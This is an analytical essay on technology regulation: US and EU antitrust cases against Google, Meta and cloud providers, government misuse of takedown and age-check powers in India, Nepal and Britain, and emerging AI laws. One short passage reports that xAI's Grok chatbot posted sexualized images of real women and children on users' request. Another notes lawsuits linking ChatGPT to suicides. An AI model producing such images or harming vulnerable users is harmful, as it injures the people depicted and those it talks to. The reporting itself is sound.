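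Google wants the appeals court to throw out the whole search monopoly verdict, and argues in its brief that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The Justice Department and Google asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). In October they were still disputing what the existing order requires (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

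### Google keeps its advertising business

When someone opens a news page, advertisers use buying tools to bid for space on it in a fraction of a second. The publisher offers the space through a program called an ad server, and an exchange runs the auction. Google owns a leading product at every stage. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally tied its exchange, AdX, to its ad server, DFP, so that publishers who needed the exchange had to take the server too.

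The Justice Department asked the judge to make Google sell its ad exchange, AdX, and its ad server for publishers, DFP. She refused in September 2026, and TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* quotes her as calling a sale "neither realistic nor needed". Google must instead make DFP work as well with rival exchanges as it does with AdX. The order lasts six years, while the government wanted fifteen.

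Montoya reports that Brinkema thought a breakup would be too complex and objected that no buyer had committed to AdX, although companies rarely commit to buying a business before they have examined it. Brinkema also said AI might threaten advertising on ordinary websites, but acknowledged that its effect there was less advanced than in search.

Reason's *Judge rejects Trump administration's plan to break up Google's ad business* (2026) defends the refusal by arguing that a breakup would punish Google for building the best product. But in the ruling that Vaheesan quotes, Brinkema found that publishers used DFP because Google controlled the exchange, "not because they viewed it as a superior product."

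The complexity of a sale is a better argument against it. The order could also achieve a lot if Google follows it. PubMatic, a competitor, says the order opens both sides of the market for the first time in about 15 years. But Google will still profit from favoring itself, so a court-appointed monitor has to catch it each time. Brinkema also rejected nearly all the proposed protections against retaliation. The Justice Department has praised the order but has not ruled out an appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

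### Why the Meta case failed

The FTC argued that Meta had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to remove competitors, and asked a court to make it sell them. To win, the FTC had to show that Meta was a monopoly at the time of the trial in 2025, regardless of whether it had been one when it bought the apps. Whether Meta was a monopoly depended on which apps it competed with.

The FTC defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left Snapchat as Meta's only large rival. If Americans spent 100 million hours a day on such apps, 80 million of them on Facebook and Instagram, Meta would have 80% of the market. Including TikTok and YouTube, with another 140 million hours, would reduce its share to a third, well below what American courts usually regard as a monopoly.

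Economists usually define a market by asking where customers would go if a product became slightly worse or more expensive. If many of Meta's users would switch to TikTok, TikTok belongs in the same market. Judge James Boasberg had unusually good evidence on this from outages. When Facebook and Instagram were down, people turned to TikTok and YouTube, and when TikTok was briefly unavailable in the United States in January 2025, they turned to Meta's apps. Friends' posts also accounted for only 17% of Americans' time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram. Boasberg ruled in November 2025 that Meta had no monopoly.

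The FTC's market definition might have worked in 2014. But the agency reviewed and allowed the Instagram purchase, then didn't sue until 2020, after TikTok had arrived. Boasberg's ruling therefore doesn't establish that the purchases were harmless. Competition between Meta and TikTok also doesn't make users free to leave, since many students in Bursztyn's experiment felt trapped on both Instagram and TikTok.

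### What the DMA has changed

The Commission has fined three gatekeepers. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million for stopping developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million for making users either accept tracking or pay for a subscription. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million for favoring its own services in search and restricting developers on its app store (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*). The search decision covers shopping, flights, trains, hotels, maps, translation, sports results and games (European Commission, 2026, *Case DMA.100193*). Google had told the Commission in 2025 that its original changes were sufficient and that it had made no more. The Commission gave it 60 days to change its practices or face daily fines (Tanti, 2026, *Google fined €890 million in first EU penalty under digital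 rulebook*).

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which accompanied the first official review of the law in April, has the fullest evidence of what happened to users and competitors:

| Change under the DMA | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone owners choose a browser from a list | Firefox's daily users doubled in Germany and France; Aloha's new users rose 250% | The browser makers |
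| Users can refuse to let a gatekeeper combine their data | More than 45% refuse at some gatekeepers, and up to 90% in some cases | The Commission |
| Apple simplified the installation of rival app stores | The share of people who gave up partway fell from 65% to 25% | One developer, Epic Games |
| Developers can ask to use more of a phone's features | Apple released solutions for 22 requests and Google for none | The gatekeepers |
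| Google must offer rivals its search data | No meaningful uptake | The Commission |

The refusals are the most impressive result, because they show how little the earlier data collection reflected what users wanted. The browser gains are smaller than they sound, because the small browsers' growth was measured against their own past audiences and not against Safari's. A browser that doubles its share from 1% of users still has only 2%. The change to app store installations is easier to attribute to the law, because Apple made it after the Commission had accused it of breaking the rules.

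The last row suggests that data sharing, a central part of the remedy in the American search case, may be hard to make effective. Google has had to offer its data to European competitors since March 2024, but they told the Commission that they wanted more useful data. In January 2026 the Commission began to specify what Google must provide.

Some businesses say the changes have hurt them. Google made room in its search results for comparison and booking sites, and trade associations say that some retailers lost 40–50% of their unpaid traffic and that small hotels lost 20–30% of their web traffic or direct sales. These are the associations' own figures, and other changes to search may have contributed to the losses. But the complaint makes sense, because a hotel that loses direct bookings has to rely more on sites like Booking.com, which is itself a gatekeeper.

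The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) called the Digital Markets Act "fit for purpose". In *The EU's Marking of Its Own Digital Markets Act Homework Found Wanting*, Howell (2026) objects to the Commission judging a law it also enforces. The complaint is fair, especially as many of the figures come from companies that want more enforcement. The European consumer organization BEUC sees more choice for consumers but says the gatekeepers too often get around the rules.

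### What counts as success

Fines are the easiest result to count but one of the least informative, because there would be none if the DMA worked perfectly. The three DMA fines total €1.59 billion, less than 0.2% of the companies' combined annual revenue. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for its advertising technology under ordinary competition law, nearly twice the DMA total.

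The firms' market shares have changed little. Google still handled about nine in ten of the world's searches in 2025, five years after the Justice Department sued it.

The evidence on app prices is limited and not very encouraging. A 2025 study by the consultancy Analysis Group, which Apple paid for, found that developers whose commissions fell by about 10 percentage points under Apple's new European terms kept prices the same or raised them for about 90% of their products. The study covered only a few months, and fairer terms for developers are one of the DMA's aims whether or not prices fall.

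Private lawsuits have done at least as much for developers in the United States as the government has. Epic Games persuaded a jury in December 2023 that Google's app store was an illegal monopoly, and Google has since agreed to lower its fees.

The US government won two cases against Google but didn't get a breakup in either. That is a fairer criticism of the American effort than James Ball's claim that Lina Khan "shot and missed". Ball is right that the companies came out of her term richer and more dominant, but of the five cases in the table, her agency began only the one against Amazon. It inherited the Meta case from Trump's first administration, and the Justice Department brought the others. Four years is also too short a period to judge by, since the search case took nearly that long to reach a verdict.

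Khan's defenders say much of her effect was in deals that companies never attempted, which nobody can count directly. Vaheesan cites a congressional finding that Google made more than 260 acquisitions between 2001 and 2020, or about 13 a year. From September 2023 to the end of 2025, the seven gatekeepers together reported 55 planned acquisitions to the Commission, between three and four a year each. The counts aren't strictly comparable, and higher interest rates also discouraged deals. Regulators clearly did stop some deals, such as Amazon's purchase of iRobot, the maker of Roomba vacuum cleaners, which Amazon abandoned in January 2024. That case also shows the harm that blocking a deal can do, because iRobot went bankrupt the next year and its Chinese manufacturer took it over.

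Any deterrent effect competition law had on large acquisitions has weakened. American and European authorities let Google buy the security company Wiz for $32 billion, Google's largest acquisition.

Competition law's effect on the firms' political influence is the hardest to measure, and the evidence is mixed. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly lobbied Trump to settle the Meta case, but Trump's FTC took it to trial, and his Justice Department tried to break up Google. In Britain, a government eager for investment replaced the chair of the competition authority in January 2025 with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business.

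The DMA has slowly opened some markets, so it has achieved more than Ball concluded. But it has not yet made any of the large technology firms noticeably smaller or easier for most businesses to do without.

### The same firms in AI

OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies founded since 2015, compete with Google to build the best AI models, so the largest technology firms don't control AI the way Google controls search. But AI developers need enormous computing power, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell more than 60% of the world's cloud computing. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025, and Amazon and Google have both invested billions in Anthropic. Nvidia, which was not a target of the early techlash, supplies most AI chips, though Google and Amazon also design their own.

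FTC staff examined these partnerships in a report published in January 2025, just before Khan left office. They found that AI developers had agreed to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. Amazon can therefore invest in Anthropic, get some of the money back as sales, and share in the profits if Anthropic beats Amazon's own models. The developers gain too, since few other companies could have supplied so much computing power so quickly.

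Merger law has been a poor tool for limiting large technology firms' influence over AI start-ups. An authority can usually review a deal only if the buyer gains control or significant influence over a business of a certain size. Britain's competition authority concluded that it had no power to investigate further Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI or Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. A company can also hire a start-up's staff and license its technology without buying it. When Microsoft did this with the AI company Inflection in 2024, the British authority ruled that the deal counted as a merger, then cleared it.

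The European Commission at least learns of more of these deals, because gatekeepers must report planned acquisitions in the digital sector, whatever their size. The vast majority of those reported in 2025 concerned AI. The reporting duty does not give the Commission power to block acquisitions, but the Commission can alert national authorities to them.

Many respondents to the Commission's review of the DMA wanted it extended to AI, but the Commission chose to enforce the existing rules, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*. In January 2026 the Commission began to specify how Google must give rival AI assistants the same access to Android phones that Gemini has. It is also using ordinary competition law against Google's use of publishers' content for AI and against a Meta policy that kept rival chatbots off WhatsApp. The WhatsApp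 case is promising because the Commission threatened emergency measures while the market was still young, whereas the FTC sued Meta eight years after Meta bought Instagram.

Cloud computing had escaped the DMA because the law's automatic thresholds count users, and a cloud company may have relatively few customers that each serve millions of people. The Commission can also designate a company based on its importance, and in June 2026 it preliminarily found that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure qualified. TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人* reports the Commission's reasoning that businesses now choose cloud services based on AI tools and partnerships, and that much of the growth from AI stays with these two companies.

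In December 2026, the European Commission confirmed its designations of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers* reports that the companies have six months to comply, and that the Commission found proprietary technical features made it hard for customers to leave. Easier switching would help a start-up move its models to a cheaper cloud, but it would not affect Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. Lawmakers wrote the DMA with consumer services such as app stores and search engines in mind, so the Commission is studying whether the law's duties suit cloud computing and plans to report by May 2027.

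## Whether governments misuse the new powers

People worry about the misuse of takedown deadlines, age checks and access to private messages, but few worry that a government will use competition law to silence its critics. Some governments, including elected ones, have clearly misused takedown powers since 2017. But many of the worst offenders were already censoring the internet before the techlash, and courts and legislatures have stopped several bad laws before they did much damage.

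### Did Germany give censors a model?

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took full effect in January 2018. It gave large social networks 24 hours after a user's complaint to remove a "manifestly unlawful" post, and seven days to remove other unlawful posts. Fines could reach €50 million. Human Rights Watch, quoted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, objected that the law turned companies into "overzealous censors".

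The removal figures don't suggest that platforms deleted everything in doubt. *The Digital Berlin Wall*, a report for the Danish think tank Justitia, says that YouTube removed 23% of the 388,824 items users reported under the law in the first half of 2020 (Mchangama and Alkiviadou, 2020). Mchangama and Alkiviadou suspect that the law had a larger indirect effect, because platforms tightened their own rules to avoid trouble. Facebook's worldwide removals of hate speech rose from 2.5 million in early 2018 to 9.6 million in early 2020. Better detection software explains part of that rise, and outsiders can't check how many of the posts were lawful because Facebook doesn't publish what it deletes.

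Justitia's main claim was that other governments had copied Germany. *The Digital Berlin Wall* (Mchangama and Fiss, 2019) listed 13 countries that had adopted or proposed similar rules, and the 2020 report of the same name brought the total to 25. Of the 24 countries for which the reports give Freedom House ratings, only Australia, Austria, Britain and France were rated "free".

However, a rule's resemblance to the German law is weak evidence that a government copied it. Of the 11 countries new to the second report, four cited the German law, two had an indirect link to it, and the researchers found no link for the other five. Kenya issued its 24-hour rule for political posts the same summer Germany passed its law, but did not publicly cite it. Vietnam was already imprisoning bloggers by then. Mchangama and Fiss concede that several of these governments could have tightened their rules without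 a German example.

Some governments have used Germany's reputation to justify their own speech laws. When Malaysia banned fake news in 2018, its communications minister said that Germany had "its own anti-fake news law". Germany had no such law, since NetzDG covered posts that were already crimes, such as incitement to hatred. According to EFF, Venezuela also invoked Germany to justify a vague law against hatred that carries up to 20 years in prison.

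The governments that copied Germany's law could have censored without it, but it gave them a reply to Western critics and popularized the convenient method of threatening one platform instead of pursuing thousands of users. The copies often dropped the original's limits. Cambodia's version covered "incitement to generate anarchy", a phrase that could describe almost any protest.

### The same age limit under different governments

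Perrino counted 11 countries that had passed or implemented national age limits for social media by October 2026: Australia, Brazil, China, Egypt, Gabon, Indonesia, Malaysia, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and Vietnam. Seven had put theirs into force. Freedom House rates at least five of the 11 "not free".

The list doesn't prove that age limits are a tool of repression, because dictators may also want to protect children from social media. Perrino thinks politics and national security are motives in a minority of cases, but admits that this is a subjective judgment. The limits also differ, applying to children under 15 in the UAE (Tusing, 2026, *UAE bans social media for under-15s*) and under 16 in Australia.

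The risk of misuse depends more on what happens to the data collected for age checks than on the age limit itself. Australia's law requires companies to destroy the information they collect for an age check once they have used it. A Vietnamese decree, in force since December 2024, protects children under 16 by requiring parents to register their accounts. But it also requires platforms to verify every account with a phone number or national identity number, keep the records and give them to the authorities on request, so critics of the government lose their anonymity.

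In China an age limit adds little to the state's power, because platforms have had to register users' real identities since 2017. The danger is greater in countries where people can still post anonymously but the government has shown it wants to stop them. Turkey restricted access to X, Instagram and YouTube for almost two days in March 2025, after police detained the mayor of Istanbul, President Erdoğan's main rival. A national system of identity checks would make it easier for the government to find people who post about an arrest like this.

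Other governments have looked at the same problem and decided against a full ban, among them Estonia, Mexico and South Africa.

### India's three-hour rule

India offers the best evidence that an elected government will misuse takedown powers. Its Information Technology Act provides two ways to remove a post. Under Section 69A, a ministry can follow a formal procedure and order a platform to block the post. The Supreme Court upheld this power in 2015 because of its safeguards. Under Section 79(3)(b), a platform loses its legal protection for users' posts if it leaves unlawful material up after an official notifies it.

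The second route was meant to be a rule about liability, but officials now use it to send notices that are in effect orders. In October 2024 the Home Ministry opened an online portal called Sahyog, through which ministries, state governments and police send these notices directly to platforms. The Wire found no independent review process in the portal's manual. In February 2026 the government cut the time platforms have to comply from 36 hours to three and required them to block identical copies automatically.

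The results depend on what one counts. The figures for Meta come from Zahra's *Meta’s content restrictions in India surge 131-Fold to 54.4 Lakh* (2026), and those for Google come from Free Press Journal's *Digital Content Under Scrutiny* (2026). The total for all orders comes from Iyer's *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (2026), which cites Reporters Without Borders.

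| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Items Meta restricted in India | 41,400 (July–December 2025) | 5.44 million (January–June 2026) |
| Government removal requests to Google | About 2,500 (July–December 2025) | 4,006 (January–June 2026) |
| Removal orders by Indian authorities | 2,300 (October 2024–October 2025) | Nearly 200,000 (March–July 2026) |

The 131-fold increase in six months overstates the growth in government censorship. Meta says that most of its restrictions reflect automated compliance, not a matching rise in orders, and requests to Google rose by only 61%. The earlier total for all orders is also far too low. X alone received 29,118 government requests in the first half of 2025, according to BOOM's *X Corp Appeals Karnataka HC Again, Cites 91% Compliance Rate*. *Freedom of expression* (Root, 2025) cites official data showing just over 300 requests in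 roughly the same year as the 2,300. Still, 200,000 orders in five months is about 1,300 a day, too many for anyone to consider carefully within three hours. Meta has reportedly connected its systems to Sahyog so that requests go through without an employee looking at them.

India and Indonesia accounted for 96% of the items Meta restricted under local laws worldwide in that half-year, so automated blocking on this scale is not yet normal elsewhere.

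#### What disappeared

In May 2026 India's chief justice compared unemployed young people to cockroaches, and some of them founded a satirical party, the Cockroach Janta Party. Its Instagram page gained almost 25 million followers. After it led a protest on July 20, Instagram temporarily blocked the page in India, citing a "legal request". In October, a day after another protest, Instagram blocked a video with 11 million views that showed police trying to drag a woman away from a pole. Iyer reports that the government also told Meta to review its algorithms so that users wouldn't see too much of a "limited set of narratives".

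*Censorship by Uncertainty*, by the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in, documents about 40 cases from 2026, including a cartoon about Prime Minister Narendra Modi and a fact-check of a false rumor about the protesters. Software that removes every copy of a video may well also remove posts that debunk it. In another case, Instagram restricted a report on land for a proposed Google data center after it had reached 2.6 million views. *India*, by Reporters Without Borders (RSF), attributes that removal to government orders, which in this case protected a large technology firm from criticism.

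According to Surya and Usmani in *Blocked, never told why*, the government replies that most takedowns in the past two years concerned financial fraud, child abuse material and crimes against women and children. That may be true. Fraudsters don't complain to a digital rights group when their content is taken down, so a list of complaints will overrepresent journalists. But the government could settle the matter by publishing its orders, and it did not answer a request for information about the portal's notices. Even if 95% of the 200,000 orders were justified, 10,000 would be unjustified.

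#### Who gave the order?

Many users can't find out whether a government has misused its new powers. *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* (Singh, 2026) describes a journalist who received two notices from police inspectors and says that the inspectors' superiors knew nothing about the notices. In Kerala, Meta removed dozens of posts critical of the state government in August. Meta said that it had received a legal request from the government, but the chief minister denied asking for the removals. It remains unknown who wrote the request. In November, X told the Delhi High Court that it had received notices from an impostor using the name of the Delhi Police (webindia123, *Delhi HC disposes of IFF, SFLC pleas*, 2026).

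X has challenged the Sahyog portal in court, although it says it complied with 91% of Indian requests in early 2025. In September 2025 the Karnataka High Court ruled against X. Verdictum's *No Social Media Platform Can Treat Indian Marketplace As A Mere Playground* quotes the court's view that social media cannot be left in "a state of anarchic freedom". The court also held that X, as a foreign company, cannot claim the right to free speech. JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) calls the reasoning on this point weak. The ruling makes orders harder to contest on free speech grounds, because the platform that receives an order cannot claim the right, and the users who can often don't know who gave the order.

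X appealed that November (Plumber, 2025, *X Corp Moves Karnataka High Court In Appeal Against Ruling*). In July 2026 the Supreme Court stayed the appeal and three similar cases after the government asked to have them all moved there (Bar and Bench, *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*). Courts often combine related cases, but the stay did not stop the notices. The Bombay High Court has since adjourned its cases indefinitely (Free Press Journal, *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*). X has also asked the Gujarat High Court to change a direction that X join the portal (LiveLaw, 2026, *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction*).

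The techlash is weak in India, so these cases are better evidence of what governments can do with takedown powers than of what public hostility leads to.

### Nepal blocks 26 platforms

On September 4, 2025, Nepal's government ordered internet providers to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube and X, because they had missed a deadline to register with the authorities. TikTok had registered and stayed online. The registration rule was ordinary, much like Brazil's, and Nepal's Supreme Court had said that platforms should register.

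But young Nepalis had been using the platforms to mock the luxurious lives of politicians' children, and about two million Nepalis live abroad and use the same platforms to call home. On September 8, large crowds marched in Kathmandu. Police fired on them, and at least 19 people died that day. The government lifted the block that night, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day as protesters set fire to the parliament building. More than 70 people died in the unrest.

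Context notes that the protesters were angry about corruption as well as the block, so the block alone didn't bring down the government. It is hard to know whether ministers wanted to silence critics or just to make the companies register. Either way, the decision was reckless, because it cut off most of the country's online conversation when companies failed to register. Brazil, by contrast, blocked one company that had defied specific court orders.

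A government that only wants to silence people online doesn't need a law on platforms, because it can restrict internet access instead. Context reports that Tanzania did this for five days during its October 2025 election, and that shutdowns across Africa have doubled in less than a decade.

### British arrests and the Online Safety Act

Critics of Britain's Online Safety Act often cite how many people police arrest for what they write online. The Times reported that 37 police forces made 12,183 such arrests in 2023, up 58% from 2019. Police could not have used the Online Safety Act to make these arrests, because its new speech offenses took effect on January 31, 2024. They used the Malicious Communications Act of 1988 and the Communications Act of 2003, which makes it a crime to send a "grossly offensive" message over a public network.

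The arrest total also includes people who threatened or harassed a former partner, so it doesn't measure how many people were arrested for their political views. But courts sentenced only about 1,100 people for these offenses in 2023, roughly one for every 11 arrests. Some of that gap will be due to victims who withdrew their complaints, and some to arrests that should never have happened. In January 2025 Hertfordshire police detained two parents for hours over emails and WhatsApp messages about their daughter's school. The police took no further action and later paid them £20,000.

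Some well-known cases do not involve any of these laws. Lucy Connolly received a 31-month sentence for a post about setting fire to hotels that housed asylum seekers. She had pleaded guilty to stirring up racial hatred under a 1986 law.

The Online Safety Act created an offense of sending a message one knows to be false in order to cause real harm. In August 2024 a court jailed a man under it for three months for pretending, in a TikTok livestream, that rioters were chasing him. He may not have deserved prison, but the offense is much narrower than the older one of sending "grossly offensive" messages. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had proposed replacing the older wording with a test based on harm. Ministers dropped that proposal in 2022 after critics said it threatened free speech, which left the vaguer law in place.

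### When identity documents leak

In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that hackers who had broken into a customer support system might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Most of the documents came from people who had appealed against a decision about their age, a group that face scans are likely to misjudge.

The 70,000 people affected were only about one in 3,000 of Discord's monthly users, but most of the others had never sent a document, so the risk to those who had was much higher than that. People can quickly change a leaked password, but not their face or date of birth.

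Companies also hold such files for reasons other than age laws. Tea, an app on which women warn each other about men they have dated, collected selfies and identity photographs to keep men out. In July 2025 hackers took about 13,000 of these images.

The risk of a serious leak rises with the number of companies that store documents. If each company has a 1% chance of a serious leak in a given year, and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one among 50 companies is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. A single national store would make leaks less frequent but much larger. Deleting the document after the check avoids both problems, provided that the company's support staff and contractors delete their copies too.

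### Apple and the message-scanning proposal

Britain's demand for access to Apple users' encrypted data illustrates the civil-liberties argument that such powers can weaken security. In January 2025 the government secretly ordered Apple to provide a way into encrypted iCloud backups, including those of people outside Britain. The Washington Post revealed the order the next month. Apple then stopped offering its strongest backup encryption in Britain rather than build a way around it, which left British customers less secure than those elsewhere.

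American officials objected, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the Financial Times reported a second order, limited to British users. Foreign pressure apparently did more to narrow the demand than any British safeguard. The British government, which neither confirms nor denies such orders as a matter of policy, issued them under the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, a law written to help police and spies, not to discipline technology firms.

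The EU's 2022 proposal to require scanning of private messages for child abuse images has been weakened during negotiations. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025, after opposition from Germany and several other countries, the national governments dropped compulsory scanning from their own version and asked for voluntary scanning instead. Compulsory scanning was the power that civil-liberties groups feared most, but they still dislike the text, partly because it tells the Commission to reconsider compulsory scanning later.

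### Where courts and regulators held back

Other warnings have not come true because courts or voters intervened. The Future of Free Speech's *The Digital Berlin Wall* approvingly cites two examples from its list of laws supposedly copied from Germany's. France's constitutional court struck down most of a 24-hour takedown law in June 2020, before it took effect. Malaysia repealed its fake-news law after voters changed the government.

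India's courts have also ruled against the government. In 2023 the government gave itself the power to have an official unit label posts about its work as false. Platforms that left those posts up would have risked losing their legal protection. The comedian Kunal Kamra sued, and the Bombay High Court struck the rule down in September 2024. Kamra is also one of the people challenging Sahyog. The earlier rule was probably easier to fight than thousands of separate notices because it was public and its target was obvious.

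Australia's eSafety Commissioner overreached in two orders to X and lost both cases within about a year. In 2024 she tried to make X hide a video of a stabbing in a Sydney church from users worldwide. A federal judge refused to extend the temporary order, partly because Australia would have been deciding what people in other countries could see, and the commissioner dropped the case. In July 2025 a tribunal overturned another order, which had made X hide a post insulting a transgender activist.

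The European Commission restrained one of its own members. Hours before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X in August 2024, Thierry Breton, the commissioner then responsible for the DSA, sent Musk a letter warning him about the law. The Commission said Breton had not cleared the letter with his colleagues, and it took no action over the interview. Breton resigned the following month, for several reasons.

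The DSA has also put posts back online. The Commission reported in early 2026 that platforms had reversed about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users had appealed since 2024, or nearly 50 million. Users who lose an appeal can go to an independent dispute body, although its decisions don't bind the platform. Both sides can cite the reversals, as evidence that an EU law has restored a great deal of speech and that platforms often make mistakes. But nearly all the decisions enforced the companies' own rules, so they are weak evidence of how well the DSA would protect someone from a government.

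### What the better cases have in common

The cases suggest that a user's chance of resisting a bad order depends heavily on whether the user hears about it.

| | Who gives the order | What the user learns | Who can overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Section 79 | Ministries and police officers | Often only that there was a "legal request" | A court, if the user can find out whom to sue |
| India, Section 69A | A ministry, after a committee of officials has considered it | Little, because the rules keep requests confidential | A court |
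| EU, orders under the DSA | A court or national authority | The reasons and how to appeal | A court |
| Britain, the Apple order | A minister, with a judge's approval | Nothing | A tribunal that can sit in secret |

X wants India to use Section 69A for every blocking order. That would be an improvement, but officials would still be reviewing other officials' decisions in secret. A judge approved Britain's order to Apple, but that evidently wasn't enough to prevent misuse. The Brazilian judge who blocked X also issued many secret orders in investigations he led himself. A court order is a good safeguard when the judge is separate from the investigation and the other side can contest the order.

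An independent regulator also helps prevent misuse, because it has less political stake in its decisions. The Australian commissioner could lose a case without embarrassing the prime minister, whereas an Indian minister who orders the removal of a protest video has a personal interest in the result. The European Commission is less independent than Ofcom, because it proposes laws and negotiates with Washington as well as enforcing the DSA.

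Publishing requests takes little effort and would do the most good in India. Researchers noticed the surge there largely because Meta publishes figures on what it restricts. A government could publish each order with the name of the office that sent it and the law it relied on. Doing so would have shown who censored the news in Kerala. The government could still withhold the link when the material is child abuse or an active fraud.

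Narrow definitions limit the damage an official can do even when the other safeguards fail. Germany's NetzDG applied only to content that broke specific criminal laws, a limit missing from most of the harmful laws modelled on it.

Expiry dates are less reliable, because legislatures often renew powers without much thought. The EU's temporary permission for voluntary message scanning was due to end in 2024, and legislators extended it to April 2026. But a deadline means that supporters of a power have to win a vote to keep it, when otherwise its opponents would have to win one to repeal it. In the United States, the law behind the government's bulk collection of phone records was about to expire in 2015, and Congress ended the bulk collection in order to renew the rest. The law came up for renewal again in March 2020 and lapsed because the two houses failed to agree.

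## What the backlash does to AI regulation

Public anger about AI has produced laws mainly where people can see a harm and name someone who could stop it. Examples include higher electricity bills, fake nude pictures of classmates, and chatbots that talk to suicidal teenagers. Job losses usually don't fit this pattern, because few employers say that software replaced someone. A catastrophe caused by a very capable AI model is also remote from most voters' experience, and the laws that address that risk came about differently.

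| Complaint | Main example | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power bills and water | New York's moratorium | A statewide pause on new data centers | In force since July 2026 |
| Harm to children | California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots need a procedure for users who mention suicide, and must remind minors that they are talking to software | In force since January 2026 |
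| Sexual deepfakes | US Take It Down Act | Platforms must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of the victim's request | In force for platforms since May 2026 |
| Lost jobs | No major law | | |
| Catastrophic risk | California's SB 53 | The largest developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| Catastrophic risk | New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | Takes effect in January 2027 |

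### Complaints that became laws

Data centers have attracted the most legislation. Researchers at Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy counted more than 190 state bills on them in the first 11 months of 2025, about nine times as many as in 2024. More than two dozen became law. S&P Global reported that a group of governors pledged in January 2026 to "allocate costs to data centers and protect residential customers". By June, governors were dropping policies meant to attract the industry, according to MLex's *The new politics of data centers*.

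Many places then stopped building data centers altogether. Interconnected, a newsletter that tracks local moratoriums, counted 55 active ones in April 2026 and 183 by August. *Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Lands as $130 Billion in Projects Stalled Nationwide* (Zafar, 2026) reports that 14 states had considered statewide bans by July, and that Maine's failed by one vote.

Rules for chatbots followed deaths linked to their use. By late 2025, OpenAI faced seven lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT had led people with no earlier mental health problems to suicide, Context reports. California's SB 243 imposes modest duties on companies, but the law has more force because people can sue companies that violate it. Australia extended its child-safety measures to chatbots in October 2025, and US Senator Josh Hawley has proposed barring minors from companion chatbots.

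The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. It also protects platforms that remove an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful. That gives platforms the usual reason to delete when in doubt, though the law covers a narrower category than "harmful content" and victims have a strong case for quick removal.

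Governments moved even faster against Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI. Around New Year 2026, X users began asking it to undress women in photographs, and it posted the results publicly, including sexualized images of children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January, and Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations. X limited the image tool to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. Most of the government responses needed no new AI law. Ofcom used the Online Safety Act and the Commission used the DSA, applying rules written for social media to an AI chatbot.

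Worries about work have led to very little regulation. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to fire or discipline people. New York asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether automation was a reason, but this doesn't protect anyone's job. One reason for the lack of progress is that people who fear for their jobs don't agree on a remedy. Towns also have less power over how companies use AI than over data centers, since they can refuse a data center a permit but can't stop a company in another state from using a chatbot.

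### The laws on catastrophic risk

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most heavily to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They must normally report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers. A violation can cost up to $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The state cannot stop a company from releasing a model just because its safety plan is poor.

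New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker version that December, after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law.

Public anger had little to do with either. Newsom vetoed a tougher bill in 2024, asked a group of experts for advice, and signed SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, in September 2025, before most Americans had heard of data center moratoriums. A few legislators, advocates and companies worked out the details while the public paid little attention, as Culpepper would expect for rules on an obscure subject. He would also expect the rules to favor the companies, and the small fines suggest that they do.

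### Congress, Trump and the states

Public anger may have a larger effect on whether these state laws survive. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of Trump's budget bill. Senators rewrote it as a condition on federal money. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a shorter ban with its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, then abandoned the deal because she thought it would leave children and musicians unprotected. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure.

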